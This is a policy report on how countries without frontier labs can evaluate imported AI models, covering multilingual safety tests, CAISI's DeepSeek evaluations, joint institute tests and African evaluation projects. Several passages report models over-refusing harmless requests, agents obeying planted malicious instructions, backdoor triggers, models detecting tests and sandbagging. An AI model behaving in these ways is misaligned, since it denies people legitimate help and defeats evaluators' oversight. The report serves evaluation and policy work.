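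Scoring is difficult because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can look safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time in four languages with less training data. But the models could work out what the user wanted in 99.2% of the English cases and in only 10% to 48.4% of cases in the other languages. Many of the harmless answers were nonsense, or replies about the language itself. Azime and colleagues found the same pattern in African languages and call it "incidental non-assistance". Such a model has not learned to refuse, so it may become more dangerous when the developer improves its grasp of the language.

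Models can also refuse too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests. A clinic that chose a model only for its low rate of harmful answers might get one that refuses to discuss medicines. Evaluators therefore need to sort responses into at least four categories: a proper refusal, a useful answer to a harmless request, a harmful answer, and an answer that makes no sense.

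Someone who speaks the language being tested has to check the scoring. For one set of Hausa tests in Onuoha's audit, an AI judge agreed with human reviewers only 69.4% of the time. If a tester used that judge to look for failures that occur 5% of the time, most of the failures it reported could be the judge's mistakes.

Language can also affect a model's political answers. CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on questions where the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. According to CAISI, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A country that relied on results in a language its citizens don't use could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they would encounter these talking points.

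### Local law, medicine and particular services

A model may be fluent in a country's language and still get its law wrong. This is probably the easiest gap for a national evaluator to fill, because the experts live in the country. Law lecturers could write 400 questions about tenancy, inheritance and labour rights, and agree on the correct answers before anyone sees the model's. If the model answered 88% correctly, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Pharmacists could do the same with the national list of essential medicines, including the brand names that patients use.

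Fresh questions also avoid what researchers call contamination. Models learn from text on the internet, and if that text included a benchmark's answers, the score measures memory as much as skill. *The State and Fate* found that 87% of the releases it examined provided no analysis of contamination. A ministry can avoid the problem by writing its own questions, provided that it doesn't publish them in its report and the developer can't save them during testing. Running downloaded weights is the surest way to keep the questions from the developer.

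Comparing two products takes fewer questions than measuring either one precisely. Suppose a ministry puts the same 400 questions to both. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help it choose. If product A gets 40 questions right that product B gets wrong, and B gets 16 right that A gets wrong, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 comparisons of equally good products. The ministry can then prefer A with some confidence, although their scores differ by only six percentage points.

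The choice of model can matter more in a neglected language than in a widely used one. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through sequences of languages and back, then scored the results. Several leading models did well in widely used languages, with the best averaging 91. In African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next model scored 43.7. A ministry that used a general ranking to choose a model for these languages could easily buy the wrong one.

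To decide whether a model suits a particular service, evaluators have to test it with the people who will use it. For an advice line on tenants' rights, they could ask 50 tenants to describe a problem to the model in their own words and have a lawyer judge whether each tenant knows what to do afterwards. A model that scored well on the law lecturers' questions might fail this test because tenants leave out the date on the lease. Foreign evaluators are unlikely to run such a test, but the importing country can do so with only black-box access.

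### How the US government tested DeepSeek

The United States has frontier labs, but it has also assessed imported models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. The evaluation compared the three with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

In CAISI's tests, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models in a simulated environment as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions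 planted to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI's evaluators ran the weights on their own machines rather than using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This gave them control over the model and prevented DeepSeek from changing it during the tests. But the results may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which could have extra filters, and they do not show what the company does with users' data.

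The evaluation was not politically neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the findings with the words "American AI dominates". The report was more careful. It described its results as preliminary and its measurements as having known limitations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

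The numbers are still worth taking seriously. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests, which is rarely possible with an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but it found that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost less on five of seven benchmarks.

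CAISI's (2026) evaluation of V4 Pro, carried out in April and published in May, is also the better example of how to check a developer's claims. Evaluators first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond to make sure they had set the model up correctly. They had chosen their benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of the nine were not public. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

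The gap was widest on the tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 44% on CAISI's unpublished software test, against 78% for the best American model in the comparison, and 46% against 79% on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was only 90% to 96%. DeepSeek's numbers could still be accurate, because a company naturally reports the benchmarks on which its model does well. Even so, CAISI independently established a relevant fact that contradicted the developer. A smaller country could use the same method with questions about its own laws.

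### What outside tests can hardly show

A model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons or break into computer systems, are among the hardest to measure from outside. Testers need specialists to write the tasks and judge the answers, and they have to keep both secret. They also need to elicit the model's best performance, because it may fail a task due to poor instructions or too little computing time. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons. An inexperienced team is likely to underestimate a model by even more and report that a dangerous one is harmless.

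Even experienced institutes publish provisional results. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The result is useful as a ranking, but a third country cannot repeat the comparison because the American models were unnamed. A lower score than a rival's also does not prove that a model is safe.

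These abilities are also getting harder to measure as they grow. METR tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with answers that testers can check. To find out how long a task takes, evaluators have to pay skilled people to do it. If three people each attempt 100 tasks of 27 hours, they will need 8,100 hours, or about four person-years of work. By the time they finish, there will probably be a better model. A country with a few dozen engineers could not keep up alone.

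Tests can also miss behaviour that has been deliberately hidden. Someone could train a model to insert a flaw into a computer program when a particular phrase appears and to act normally otherwise. Random tests would almost never include the phrase, so the rule of three does not help. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese open-weight models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee was arguing for an American alternative to those models, but the technical point applies to models from any country. Researchers can search more thoroughly for hidden behaviour if they can download the weights, but failing to find any is still weak evidence that the model has none.

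Testing a model's answers doesn't show how secure its developer is, such as whether the company stores the model's weights on a well-protected server. To assess that, auditors would have to examine the company's systems and speak to its staff. An importing country will generally depend on the developer or another authority for this, on terms discussed in later sections.

### When a model recognises the test

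These calculations all assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Rost adds that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

Test results can be much less informative if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 900 out of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 100 provide information about its normal behaviour, so a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of 3% in ordinary use, rather than the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 were informative. The evaluators would not know this, because they could not tell which tests the model had recognised. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem either.

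Deeper access helps a little. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it could check the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Customers of an online service often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. But even written reasoning has limits as evidence, because a model might adjust its behaviour without writing anything about it.

If a model can recognize when it is being tested, that probably distorts an assessment of a named service less than it distorts a search for dangerous abilities. A nurse's instruction about a child's antibiotics looks more like ordinary work than a list of requests about weapons does, particularly if it comes from last week's records and the evaluators mix it in with live requests. Evaluators can also compare results from before and after a launch. If a model did well in the trial but complaints then pile up, they should trust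 the complaints over the trial results.

### What the tests cost

Simple tests have become very cheap. Gaikwad's experiment in six languages took about two hours on a laptop. Using an online service costs slightly more. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, so 1,000 questions of 300 tokens with answers of 500 tokens would cost $2.26. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens per question, including its reasoning, the test would cost about $18. *The Multilingual Divide* notes that the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a test in Amharic may cost several times as much as one in English, but it would still be affordable.

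Tests of agents cost more because each task involves many steps. CAISI allowed up to one million tokens for each of its hardest software and cybersecurity tasks, with different kinds of token weighted differently. If every token cost as much as DeepSeek's output tokens, one attempt at each of the 285 cybersecurity challenges would cost at most about $1,000. Three attempts by each of three models would cost roughly $9,000, or more for models with higher prices. These figures exclude the salaries of the engineers who build a secure test environment and work out why a run failed, which will usually exceed the cost of the tokens.

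Labor is the main cost of simple tests, too. A native speaker who spends two minutes on each answer needs 33 hours to check 1,000 of them. Azime and colleagues used three speakers to label each request, which would raise the total to 100 hours. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a country would need three million tests without a failure. The tokens for that many short answers would cost under $7,000 at DeepSeek's prices, but one person would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, to read them all.

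As token prices fall, countries can afford to test more often. A ministry can rerun its whole set of questions whenever the developer updates the model, and it can test ten products instead of two. It still has to pay a pharmacist to write the questions and, unless AI judges become much more reliable in Hausa, a Hausa speaker to check the judge. Lower prices also increase use of the models. If a service grows from a million uses a year to ten million, a failure rate of 0.3% produces 30,000 failures a year instead of 3,000. The ministry then needs ten times as many tests without a failure to keep the possible number of failures where it was.

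## Who controls and pays for AI evaluation in countries without frontier labs?

Asking an AI model a thousand questions in Swahili costs a few dollars, but countries without frontier labs rarely test models alone. Governments have published three joint tests so far. Kenya took part in two, writing tasks and scoring answers, but the reports contain no record of Kenyan staff running a model. Singapore, which also has no frontier lab, led all three. African researchers outside government have often tested models using free computing credits from the models' developers.

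### Three joint tests

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes test models, research safety and share results, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an early overview on the OECD's website. In May 2024 they launched an international network at a summit in Seoul. Its mission is to promote "the safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI", as quoted in *Safer together*.

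CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, lists ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. Brazil, China, Germany and Israel have since set up their own institutes. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

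Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for the network's joint tests up to October 2026 and found three.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, two in each strand |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
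| Content | Three benchmarks | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks on fraud and leaked information, and 119 hacking challenges |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

In the pilot, the American institute ran the benchmark in 14 languages and found that Llama did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. No African institution is documented as having taken part in that analysis.

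In the more ambitious multilingual test, Singapore put the prompts to both models, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. An AI judge also assessed the answers, but the human verdict took precedence. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, both models surprisingly did worse in English than in some other languages.

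In Swahili (Kiswahili in the network's reports), the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. Vij and colleagues call them "Model A" and "Model B" and do not reveal which is which. The anonymity is understandable, because the purpose was to improve testing methods. But it prevents readers, such as a Kenyan ministry, from using the published report to choose between the models, even though Kenyan scorers established a fact that could have contradicted a developer.

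For the agent test's strand on fraud and leaked information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger.
- The request is harmless but ambiguous or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password.

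One model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the other passed 23%. Scorers failed agents for unsafe behavior, but also for refusing harmless tasks or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of refusals or trouble with the tools. With only 156 tasks and a single run, a 46% pass rate in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

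In the hacking strand, the choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting the testers varied. Both models solved many of the easier challenges and few of the harder ones. An institute that used only one of the two benchmarks could have reached a very different view of the same model.

### Kenya, Canada, Australia and Singapore

Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the ten members in every joint test. They asked who designed the test, who ran the models and who only worked on results that others had produced. The table compares four members, with the number of people that each contributed to the two later reports. (Adan and colleagues estimated these numbers from the order of the authors' names.)

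| Member | Multilingual test | Agent test | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the test, ran the models in all languages, wrote the scoring guide | Led the strand on fraud and leaks, ran the models, led the analysis | 12, then 12 |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests, proposed extra measures | 7, then 14 |
| Canada | Translated, scored and analysed Cantonese and Farsi | Translated, scored and analysed Farsi, helped analyse the hacking tests | 4, then 9 |
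| Kenya | Scored and analysed Swahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and scored Swahili, helped analyse the hacking tests | 4, then 4 |

Singapore's role shows that a country can lead this work without a frontier lab. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any of the tests, and Canada's case shows that a rich country may also run none. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea helped design the agent test without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not also run models.

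The price of computing is unlikely to be the reason. At the DeepSeek price in the previous section, rerunning all 156 Swahili tasks on two models would cost about $110, even if each task used a generous 100,000 tokens per model. Engineers' time is a more plausible obstacle, because somebody has to write and maintain simulated tools and stop agents from getting stuck in loops. Kenya and Canada may also have agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reason can't be determined from the documents.

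Australia ran models in both of the later tests, although its government did not create a national institute until November 2025. Scientists already on the public payroll presumably did its share of the work. A country with good computer scientists in its universities or research agencies may therefore be able to start testing before it has an institute.

Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the multilingual test, but in practice Kenya does not need Singapore's permission. Vij and colleagues put the prompts and scoring measures into Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and both models have downloadable weights. A Kenyan university could rerun the Swahili part and publish the results with the models named. It is less clear whether it could do the same with the agent test.

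### Four questions about control

Adan and colleagues ask four questions about any evaluation to understand why people can take part in it and still have little say over it.

**Power**, meaning who controls the evaluation, has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. A country may hold this over the whole framework, as Singapore did when it wrote the scoring guide, or over only some of the content, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models.

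**Access** covers the terms on which others provide those resources, such as who is eligible, how long access lasts and who can withdraw it.

**Adequacy** is about whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the model.

**Independence** is the ability to choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and keep going without a provider's approval.

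Evaluators can control a test's design, its infrastructure, both, or neither. Those who control neither supply labour or data for someone else's study, which Adan and colleagues call "extractive collaboration". Those who control only the design are in "dependent innovation". Those who control the design and have at least some control over the infrastructure are in "constrained independence", because money still limits them. Those who control only the infrastructure run tests that others designed, as the EU's AI Office did in the agent test.

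### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluations between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | What it evaluated | Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Independence of African evaluators |
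|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Safety in Swahili | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Agent joint test | Fraud and leaks | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google audit | Cultural bias in medical models | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Fetal scans from five African countries | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
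| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| Qhala critique | OpenAI's medical benchmark | Africans | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in universities | Africans | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | A small language model it had built | Africans | Shared | Partial |
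| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Africans | Africans | High |
| SAfriSenti | Emotion in tweets in five languages | Africans | Africans | High |

Projects that controlled the design of their evaluations were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the infrastructure. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench all come from Masakhane, an African research community that chose the questions and published the answers, but each relied on resources that a company could withdraw. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, paid for its computing with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. SAfriSenti's South African researchers used university machines and paid for some cloud computing themselves.

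Adan and colleagues admit that their definitions partly build in the result, since they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The problem goes further, because their coding guide defines "partial" independence as control over design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A project that depends on such infrastructure cannot score "high", whatever happens to it. The twelve cases therefore could not have produced a counterexample, and the finding is better understood as a way of sorting projects than as evidence about how dependence affects them.

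The coding also looks inconsistent. By the stated rule, free credits from a company count as partial control over infrastructure, so Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits, scores "partial". Masakhane's three benchmarks also ran largely on credits, yet Adan and colleagues code their infrastructure as external. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as Lelapa's venture funding, but with so few cases, recoding three would matter.

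A better test would check whether projects that depend on credits stop sooner, avoid hostile tests or leave out embarrassing results more often than projects that pay their own costs. Adan and colleagues document no case in which a provider cut off an African team or blocked a publication. This is weak reassurance, because they used only public documents, and a team that dropped an awkward test would be unlikely to announce it. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the people involved.

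The study has other limits. The twelve projects were chosen because they left enough of a public record, so they are not a representative sample. "Not documented" may only mean that nobody wrote it down, and the terms of private contracts are secret. Kenya's two joint tests appear both among the twelve projects and in the coding of the ten institutes, so the second part of the study extends the first but is not an independent check on it.

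The two highly independent projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, tested models they could run themselves. Sunbird trained its own speech models, and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones. Neither evaluated a commercial chatbot on a foreign company's servers. The cases suggest that an importing country can evaluate a model with full independence, and at modest cost, if it can hold the model on its own machines. Sunbird used about 20 hours of time on high-end graphics processors. African hospitals had no part in the Barcelona team's analysis because they lacked specialists and a say in the design. Expensive equipment was not the obstacle, since the team needed only one ordinary graphics card.

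Many of an importer's decisions also don't require independence in this sense. A health ministry that pays for online access can test a chatbot with its own questions and reject it based on the results, even if the company could close the account the following week. But if the ministry buys the chatbot and wants to keep checking it, it needs lasting access. Adan and colleagues make their strongest point here, which is that all twelve projects ran on time-limited resources. They also argue that more access on the same terms would widen participation without giving participants more control. Kenya's experience is consistent with this, since its role in design grew between the two tests but its role in running them did not.

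### Budgets and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It is a useful yardstick but an unusual institute, because it recruited from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and leading companies let it test models before release. The institute is due to receive an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, as part of a large package of AI measures that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced in October.

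Most other institutes are far smaller. The American institute started with $10 million, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024). Most institutes had about $10 million a year, according to an October 2024 estimate by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited on the personal website veda.ng. The table compares some announced sums with the British budget, at approximate exchange rates.

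| Institute | Announced funding | Share of £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| Typical institute in 2024 | About $10 million a year | 11% |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 8% a year |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | 23% if it spent everything in one year |
| India | 200 million rupees | Under 3% if it spent everything in one year |

The Australian figure comes from hey.paris, another personal site, and the Canadian and Indian figures come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous list. The list gives South Korea's institute more than 30 staff and a yearly budget of 10 to 20 million won, which is too little to pay even one employee, so its other figures may also be unreliable. The gap with Britain is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were moderately wrong.

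Kenya's position is the hardest to establish. According to the anonymous list, it has no formal institute. Adan and colleagues, who worked from the joint tests' reports, say it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no computing equipment of its own. Their account is better documented, though it includes no budget. The same four people appear in both joint reports, and if they are most of the team, losing two of them would hurt Kenya as badly as it would a small biosafety office.

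A small budget limits some tests more than others. In the multilingual test, a Swahili speaker had about 1,400 answers to score, which would take 47 hours at two minutes each. The agent test's 312 records of agents at work would take 52 hours at ten minutes each. Even a very small institute can afford a hundred hours of a native speaker's time, plus supervision.

Tests of hacking ability cost more. The joint test allowed ten attempts at each of 119 challenges, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so one set of runs on one model could use almost three billion tokens. That would cost at most about $10,000 at the DeepSeek price, and the testers ran many variations. Allowing more tokens did not help much at the time. One model reached its token limit on about 81% of failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate. Both models' gains became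 small before they reached one million tokens.

That result probably does not hold for newer models. In July 2026 Britain's institute warned that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with a tenth of the British institute's budget could still measure a chatbot's Swahili well, but it should not call a model safe based on a cheap hacking test.

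### Foundations, companies and computing credits

National governments pay for most of the institutes, so these depend less on foreign donors than many biosafety offices did. Researchers outside the institutes, however, often have to look elsewhere for computing power. The UN Development Programme estimated in 2024 that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed (cited in Adan et al.).

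The record of outside support is incomplete. Adan and colleagues traced support for the twelve projects to foundations, a development agency and many technology companies. They list no UN funding for any of the projects.

- OpenAI gave credits or access to the teams behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench.
- Google supported AfroBench and IrokoBench, and Microsoft supported Lelapa AI.
- IrokoBench also drew on Oracle, Cohere and the Lacuna Fund, which made five separate sources for one benchmark.
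- The Lacuna Fund's own backers include the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and IDRC, a Canadian development agency.
- The Hewlett Foundation paid for Sunbird's computing.

Adan and colleagues then compared the terms. None of the programmes renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply, often at the company's discretion. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. The Lacuna Fund, by contrast, requires grantees to release their data and results. This requirement protects evaluators, because a company that wanted to suppress a finding would have to ask them to breach their grant.

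OpenAI sells the models that Uhura's team tested with credits from the company, whereas the Global Environment Facility, which paid for most biosafety training, does not sell seeds. The closer parallel is Monsanto's payment to the institute that evaluated its cotton in Burkina Faso, although that contract gave Monsanto a say over the findings and nothing suggests that OpenAI's credits did.

Uhura had a second tie, since several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. If AI research resembles the studies of modified crops that Diels and colleagues surveyed, these co-authors are a greater concern than the credits. But Uhura's questions came from public benchmarks, so anyone with a few hundred dollars can probably check its scores, which is a better safeguard than most biosafety studies had.

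Free credits make sense for broad surveys like AfroBench. It covered 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark, and probably no one would have paid for it without the credits. It also has a smaller version that others can run cheaply. Credits are harder to justify when a ministry tests a product it may buy, because that test costs so little that the ministry can pay for it and avoid owing the company anything.

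Even Britain accepts resources from AI developers. It will spend £100 million on a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, so the companies are not paying for tests of their own models. But the government will negotiate with them over both the lab and the tests, and a poorer country offered free computing would be less able to insist on keeping such support separate from testing.

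### Translated tests

Members of the network borrowed most of their test questions, and some travelled badly. One prompt in the multilingual test asked, in Telugu, whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of a woman called Mika. It came from a Japanese dataset. Few Telugu speakers in India will ever need to ask about the parentage of someone in Yokohama, so the answer reveals little about how the model protects privacy there. (The model replied with a muddled story about a film star.)

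Canada's scorers found a subtler problem, which better translation would not have revealed. The network tested whether models would help people infringe copyright, and one prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped with this prompt would fail the test without breaking Canadian law.

Translation also caused some software tools to fail in the agent test. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent had to use. A low score in a language could therefore result from a translation error. Seah and colleagues checked by hand but could not test every tool.

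Standard forms caused much the same failures in biosafety, and local knowledge was the remedy in both cases. Kenyan knowledge also shaped testing in other countries. Kenya's fraud tasks made up only about 6% of the agent test, but every language used the same tasks, so testers in Japan and France had to deal with kinds of fraud that Kenyans had chosen.

Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan company, have also challenged OpenAI's HealthBench, a borrowed benchmark for medical answers. They objected that it relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence, underrepresented tropical diseases and used Western clinical practice as the default. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not run it.

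### Automated judges

AI judges save a great deal of labour, so a small institute will want to use them. In the multilingual test, the judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Swahili was not among the six. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%.

Results were worse in the agent test, where one judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The less accurate judge was a smaller model whose developer claimed support only for English, so its weaker results were predictable.

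Adan and colleagues observe that the judges were least reliable in the languages of those who had least control over the testing. This is true of the agent test, but in the multilingual test the judge did worst in Japanese, and Japan was one of the leaders, so lack of control can't be the whole explanation. When a model gave a warning and then helped anyway, or an agent started on a harmful task and paused to ask a question, people usually failed it, but the judges often passed it.

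Human scorers produced the published pass rates, so the judges' mistakes did not distort them. Those mistakes would matter to a country that relied on a judge alone to save money. Suppose human scorers would pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and the judge disagrees with them on 30. If it wrongly passes 25 and wrongly fails five, the ministry will see a pass rate of 60% instead of 40%.

None of the biosafety templates is a good equivalent of an automated judge. An official filling in a form has to reach a conclusion, but a judge supplies one, often with a fluent reason, which makes it easier to accept without thinking. The judge's errors are easy to measure, though. The network had people score every language and published how often they disagreed with the judge in each. The Cartagena Protocol's secretariat never had comparable data on the quality of the risk assessments it counted.

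### Readiness surveys and company forms

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, has a standard method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure, and the process ends in a report with recommendations. The method closely resembles the toolkit that countries used to draft their biosafety frameworks. Both help a government find missing laws and offices, but they don't require anyone to test a product, so a country could complete UNESCO's assessment without learning anything about the chatbot in its hospitals.

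A newer survey suggests that AI governance also resembles biosafety in its results. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used 22 indicators to score how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and on checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. In biosafety, too, countries set up laws and offices first and became able to carry out assessments much later, if at all.

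The scores come from public information, so they probably favour countries that publish a lot over countries that test but publish little. Several AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, contributed to the report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sensibly ask readers not to treat the scores as a ranking.

In the OECD's reporting form, introduced in 2025, AI companies describe how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers. The form resembles the dossier for a modified crop and has the same weakness, because the developer writes it. It is also weaker in some ways, since companies can decline to take part and do not have to send the form to an importing government before the model arrives. The form carries no legal duty of accuracy either, unlike a notification under the Protocol.

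Its advantage over a dossier is that everyone can read it. Since the companies answer the same questions, an official in Accra can compare two companies' answers and see whether either mentions testing in an African language. If neither does, the official knows to run that test first.

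## How much does a national evaluator depend on what AI developers provide?

A national evaluator needs only an ordinary customer account to test whether a chatbot gives sound advice in Amharic. It needs much more from the developer to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or how well the developer protects the model from theft. Most governments can only read what the developer publishes on those subjects. Access can also depend on the developer's home government. In June 2026, the United States cut foreigners off from two advanced models for almost three weeks.

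### What a government can check in a system card

A ministry considering a new model, such as one of the GPT-5.6 family that OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, will usually start with the developer's system card. The table sorts the topics these cards usually cover by what a government with a customer account can do about each.

| Subject | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| Scores on public benchmarks | Rerun them, if the company has published its settings |
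| Refusal of harmful requests | Try its own requests in its own languages |
| Abilities with the safeguards switched off | Read the company's result |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Read the company's description |
| Tests by outsiders before release | Look for the outsiders' own report |
| Safety in the country's languages | Usually run the first test itself, because few cards cover it |

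Even claims that a government can test can be hard to contradict. Suppose a developer's model card reports that the model refused 99% of harmful requests in English. An institute writes 300 such requests in Amharic and gets 30 harmful answers, so the failure rate in Amharic is probably between 7% and 14%. The English figure therefore does not carry over to Amharic, but the institute has not shown it to be wrong, because the developer made no claim about Amharic and may have used easier requests. To challenge the English figure, the institute would need the developer's questions and scoring rules, which developers often keep private so that models cannot learn the answers.

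Outside testers fill part of the gap. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help people misuse biology, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. When it considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. An importing government should look for such reports, because a developer can leave worrying findings out of its own summary. But the government would still be relying on someone else's results, which may come with caveats. METR said that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that it could not rule out deliberate underperformance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, cites this as a reason to give evaluators more than customer access.

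Britain's AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too young to certify that a model is safe, so a system card that mentions testing by the British government does not show that the government approved the model.

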